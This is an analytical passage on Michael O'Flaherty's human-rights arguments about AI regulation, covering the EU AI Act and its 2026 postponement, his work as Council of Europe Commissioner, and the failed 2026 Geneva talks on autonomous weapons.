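On 26 September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, O'Flaherty set out his views at the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin. He had five concerns, according to the text published as O'Flaherty's *Protecting Human Rights in the Digital Age*:

- AI repeats the prejudices and mistakes in its data, and feedback loops can enlarge them.
- Private companies control the technology, and their motives are efficiency, profit or an owner's personal plan for the world.
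- AI makes states more powerful, including repressive ones.
- People are handing decisions to machines, most alarmingly in autonomous weapons.
- Social solidarity weakens as people deal with machines instead of each other.

FRA's experiments directly support only the first of these, and he mixed them up slightly. He told the audience that the agency had studied feedback loops in online content moderation, but it had actually simulated them in policing.

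He then argued that governments and companies preferred to discuss AI in terms of ethics because ethics is subjective, so those who invoke it can steer it towards the result they want. By contrast, states have negotiated and accepted human rights law, and courts apply it. It is also flexible, since it lets governments limit many rights for the public good, as they did during the Covid pandemic.

This argument is persuasive about enforcement, because a family that wrongly loses its benefits can rely on a legal right in court but probably not on an ethics code. But he exaggerated the contrast. Judging whether a limit on a right is necessary and proportionate also takes moral judgement, and his colleagues on the UN Human Rights Committee had repeatedly disagreed about what a single treaty article required. He also called the whole system "binding", although the Universal Declaration of Human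 Rights, which he put at its centre, is not a treaty. The treaties themselves bind states, so a state normally has to pass a law to bind a software company.

### What he asked of the AI Act, and what it contains

He made seven demands, six of them about the content of AI laws. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024, before the changes of 2025 and 2026, only partly met most of those six.

| O'Flaherty's demand | The AI Act of 2024 | Met? |
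|---|---|---|
| No loopholes: a broad definition of AI, all companies and public bodies, all human rights | Covers both sectors, including small firms, but not military or national security uses | Partly |
| Repeated testing of high-risk systems in the setting where people use them | Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life; some users must assess its effect on rights | Partly |
| Strong oversight, with enough money and human rights expertise | National rights bodies can demand documents and request tests; states must give supervisors adequate resources | Largely, on paper |
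| A remedy for every violation | People can complain to a supervisor and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision | Partly |
| Transparency | Developers must document high-risk systems; the public cannot see police and migration entries in the EU's register | Partly |
| Continuous dialogue, including with civil society | An advisory forum, with a permanent seat for FRA | Largely |

The loopholes matter most at borders, where he had warned that a narrow definition of AI would miss simple databases. The Act applies to systems that infer from data how to produce a result, so a database that only follows rules written by people falls outside it. Kolman notes that the EU's own large migration and security databases also have until the end of 2030 to comply. A developer may also decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a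 narrow procedural task.

The rules on impact assessment are also weaker than FRA had proposed in 2020. A public job centre that uses a high-risk system to decide on benefits must first assess the effect on people's rights, but a private company that uses one to screen job applicants generally does not have to. The system's developer still has duties in both cases. The Act creates no right to compensation, though O'Flaherty had accepted that remedies might come from separate legislation.

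### Does regulation stifle innovation?

He also demanded that people challenge the argument that strict rules hold back European companies while other countries move ahead. The interviewer in Lisbon had put this argument to him, saying that American firms face fewer constraints on data and some firms in China face almost none.

O'Flaherty answered that nobody had proved this to him. He said the EU regulates according to risk, so most harmless applications face few requirements. Companies can also test products under supervision in "sandboxes", and the Act requires every member state to set one up. Above all, he argued that AI which respects human rights will earn people's trust and so succeed in the long run.

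The first two points show that the EU tried to limit the burden, but not that it succeeded. The claim about trust is a prediction, and he cited no figures on investment, sales or consumer behaviour to support it. A remark he made in FRA's Lisbon interview counts against it. He recalled a survey in which 90% of people said they would trust facial recognition at an airport more than an officer, and he called that trust "completely misplaced". If people trust systems that make serious mistakes, a company may gain little by building a better one. FRA's interviewees also often gave efficiency as their main reason for using AI.

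His stronger argument does not depend on markets. European states have promised in the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people's rights, he said in Lisbon, so they would have to regulate AI even if it did cost them something. That is a good reason to have rules, but legislators cannot use it to work out how strict the rules should be or what they will cost.

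## How was he elected Commissioner, and what has he done in the post?

Ireland nominated O'Flaherty for Commissioner for Human Rights on 28 September 2023, two days after his Dublin speech. Governments put forward six candidates. The Committee of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat, then voted on which three names to send to the Parliamentary Assembly. The Committee listed the three alphabetically because it did not wish to express a preference, according to the published letter that accompanied the list.

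One of his rivals, Meglena Kuneva, was a politician who had negotiated Bulgaria's entry into the EU, served as the country's first member of the European Commission, and represented the EU at the Council of Europe from 2018 to 2022. Austria's candidate, Manfred Nowak, had a career much closer to O'Flaherty's. He had founded a human rights institute in Vienna, led a UN study of children in detention, and been vice-chair of FRA's Management Board.

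The Assembly needed two rounds of voting, as Leblanc reported in *Irishman Michael O'Flaherty to be Council of Europe's new Commissioner*. On 23 January 2024, no candidate won the required absolute majority, more than half of the votes. The next day, a candidate needed only the most votes to win, and O'Flaherty received 104, Kuneva 70 and Nowak 37. He had 49.3% of the votes cast for the three candidates, two votes short of an absolute majority.

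He succeeded Dunja Mijatović of Bosnia and Herzegovina. She presented her last annual report to the Assembly the day before the first round, and said that Ukraine and the Western Balkans would stay on the Commissioner's agenda and that her successor would have to react quickly.

### What a Commissioner can do

The Council of Europe created the office in 1999. The Commissioner visits member states, where he meets ministers, campaigners and people whose rights are at risk, and publishes findings and recommendations. Between visits he can write to a minister or a parliament, often while a bill is under debate, and publish the letter.

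Since 2010 the Convention has also allowed the Commissioner to submit written comments and speak at hearings in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. But he cannot start a case, as the NIHRC could in Northern Ireland, or take up an individual's complaint. States may reject any of his recommendations, so he depends on ministers, members of parliament or judges finding his arguments useful.

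### The Rwanda asylum law

O'Flaherty ran into this limit in his first month. The British government wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and take in those who succeeded. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled the plan unlawful, because Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. The government then signed a treaty in which Rwanda promised not to do this, and asked Parliament to pass a law requiring judges and officials to treat Rwanda as a safe country.

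Parliament approved the law late on 22 April 2024. The next day O'Flaherty urged the government not to remove anyone under it. He also objected to its effect on judicial independence, because judges could no longer decide for themselves whether Rwanda was generally safe. The government argued that the treaty had met the Supreme Court's concerns and that removals would deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats. Within about a week, the government began detaining people for the first flights.

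No flight took off. The Labour Party won the general election in July and cancelled the scheme, and Parliament later repealed the law. O'Flaherty got the result he wanted, but Labour had already promised to scrap the scheme when he took office, so the election explains the outcome much better than his statement does.

### Oversight of generative AI

Artificial intelligence remained one of his main subjects in Strasbourg. On 6 and 7 November 2025 he consulted civil society organisations about it, and in March 2026 he published the results as *Governing generative AI: closing the gaps to protect human rights*. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content. According to the Council of Europe, participants worried that disinformation made with these tools was degrading public debate and particularly harming children, migrants, women and LGBTI people.

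Several of the report's demands concern the products themselves. Governments should:

- require companies to build safety into every AI product that children use;
- prohibit uses of AI that carry a serious risk of human rights violations;
- ensure meaningful human oversight of automated systems, especially in security and military settings;
- move to "opt-in" consent, so that companies must ask before they use people's data.

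The last of these, an opt-in rule, would change a common practice. An email provider might add an AI assistant that reads users' messages unless they find the setting that turns it off. Under the rule, the assistant would stay off until the user agreed to it.

The report also calls for money so that civil society can take part in decisions on AI, access for independent researchers and journalists to the data that AI systems use, and adequate budgets for regulators and national human rights bodies. O'Flaherty complained that lobbyists were spending millions on deregulation while organisations that defend the public interest were losing their funding. The organisations he consulted have an obvious stake in this argument, and he did not consult the companies on the other side. His complaint may still be right, but the report is better evidence of what campaigners fear than of how far lobbying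 has changed the law.

He discussed AI oversight in more detail on 15 December 2025, when he addressed members of several parliaments at Westminster. His speech, published as *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), again has seven points, most of which develop his demands of 2023. This time he also assessed Europe's progress. He thought legislators had more or less achieved a wide definition of AI, but were "not so good" at covering both public bodies and companies, and "bad" at covering security and military uses.

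He accepted that both governments and industry found it hard to test a system's effect on human rights throughout its life. He recommended HUDERIA, a method the Council of Europe has developed for this. An organisation using it studies the setting in which the system will operate, consults the people the system may affect, assesses how likely and how serious any harm would be, and plans how to reduce it. FRA had found in its 2020 interviews that organisations mostly tested technical matters, and a method like HUDERIA at least obliges them to consider other questions.

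He also proposed giving national human rights institutions a formal role where regulators lack human rights expertise. He said only Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark had done so. The idea is cheap and sensible, since these institutions already exist and know the law. But they generally employ lawyers rather than engineers, so they will still need technical help to examine complicated systems.

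He made the usual demand for a "human in the loop" more specific, saying that the person who supervises a machine must have the knowledge and authority to overrule it, and must not start to see it as a friend "rather than as a piece of kit to be controlled".

He was less convincing on transparency. He dismissed the industry's talk of a "magic box" and said that regulators could gain enough access to algorithms to control them. Even developers with complete access to a large language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Regulators can still test how a system behaves, as FRA did when it changed one word in a sentence and measured the difference. They need permission to run many such tests, and this may be more useful to them than access to the code.

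Finally, he asked states to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, warning that it "comes to nothing until it is ratified". The treaty leaves out national defence, so ratification would not close the gap he considered worst.

### The dispute over simplifying the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, less than two weeks after the consultation, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. At Westminster, O'Flaherty encouraged the EU to "stay firm" in applying the Act. In March 2026 he warned that careless simplification could send "a disastrous message that human rights are secondary to deregulation", and said that simplification "must not mean the removal of safeguards".

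The Commission denied that it was removing any protections. In its press release on the political agreement of 7 May 2026, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), it argued that the changes make the AI Act easier for businesses to apply while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. The main change was to delay the rules on high-risk systems, which the Commission said was needed so that technical standards and other guidance would be ready before those rules begin.

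A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but the bodies missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Start date under the 2024 Act | Start date after the 2026 changes |
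|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one "sandbox" for supervised testing in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

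The agreement also extended some privileges of small firms to somewhat larger ones, removed overlaps with the EU's rules on machinery, and provided for an EU-level sandbox. The Commission's AI Office gained stronger powers over certain systems, including some built into very large online platforms and search engines. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council of the EU, where the governments vote, approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

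The outcome only partly matches O'Flaherty's warning, because the deal postponed the main safeguards without abolishing them, and the new ban is of a kind his own report had called for. But the developer of a program that screens job applicants now has 16 more months before its duties under the high-risk rules begin. Until then, an applicant whom the program wrongly rejects has to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

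The Commission had a real problem with the standards, and O'Flaherty did not say how companies should manage without them. Postponement may not solve the problem either. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If the remaining standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

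Some critics wanted much bigger changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. She and O'Flaherty disagree about what the Act should require, but her description of the deal gives some support to the Commission's claim that most of the safeguards remain in place.

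An older dispute, about whether regulation stifles innovation, underlies this one. O'Flaherty had answered it in 2023 without giving figures. At Westminster he called the claim a "myth" and cited China, which he described as having both the most regulated AI industry in the world and one of the most creative. He also cited an article by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who attributes Europe's lag behind the United States to shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk, restrictive immigration policies and the lack of a single digital market.

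China's example shows that an industry can grow under heavy regulation, but not how it would have done under lighter rules. Bradford's explanation is more useful because it identifies other problems governments can fix. But even if capital markets account for most of the gap, the AI Act could still impose costs worth reducing, and O'Flaherty did not discuss how large those costs are.

### Military AI and the Geneva talks

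On 13 November 2026, O'Flaherty issued a statement on military AI systems, which the AI Act does not cover. The statement came three days before a UN conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. He called on governments to begin urgent negotiations, with precise deadlines, on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and to make progress on regulating other military uses of AI, according to Agerpres' *Consiliul Europei cere 'dezarmarea' Inteligenței Artificiale de uz militar* (2026). He did not ask armies to give up AI, although the title of his statement, the Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026), continues "the time to disarm AI is now".

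Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. O'Flaherty said that armies were already using them. He also granted that uncrewed and AI-assisted systems, used responsibly, could help protect civilians or reduce military casualties (Ancsy, 2026, *Európa Tanács*).

He argues for a treaty because machines that speed up an attack can weaken human judgement. An AI system may rely on outdated or biased data and produce unexpected results. If it proposes targets too quickly, officers have no time to verify each one or consider whether the attack is lawful. Officers who believe the machine is more accurate than they are may simply approve its proposals. A human is then only nominally in charge, and if the attack unlawfully kills civilians, it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible.

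This argument also applies to programs that only recommend targets, which can have the same effect if the officer always accepts their advice. A treaty confined to weapons that fire by themselves would not cover these programs, which is a good reason for his separate demand on other military uses. According to Agerpres, he also warned that military technology could spread to border control and the surveillance of protests, or reach armed groups, and said that the companies supplying it must respect human rights.

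The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Countries decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

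The convention's members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Seven countries, including Ireland, had proposed negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the week. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

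Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told others. But ABC News confirms the final wording and reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

Governments therefore gave O'Flaherty a date but not the negotiations he had asked for. He had little influence over Russia and the United States, the two states that campaigners blame. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States is only an observer.

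Løvold concludes that states serious about rules for autonomous weapons must now pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this in the 1990s when they negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Russia and the United States never joined that ban and probably wouldn't join a separate treaty on autonomous weapons either, but such a treaty could still bind many of the European states that O'Flaherty's office covers.
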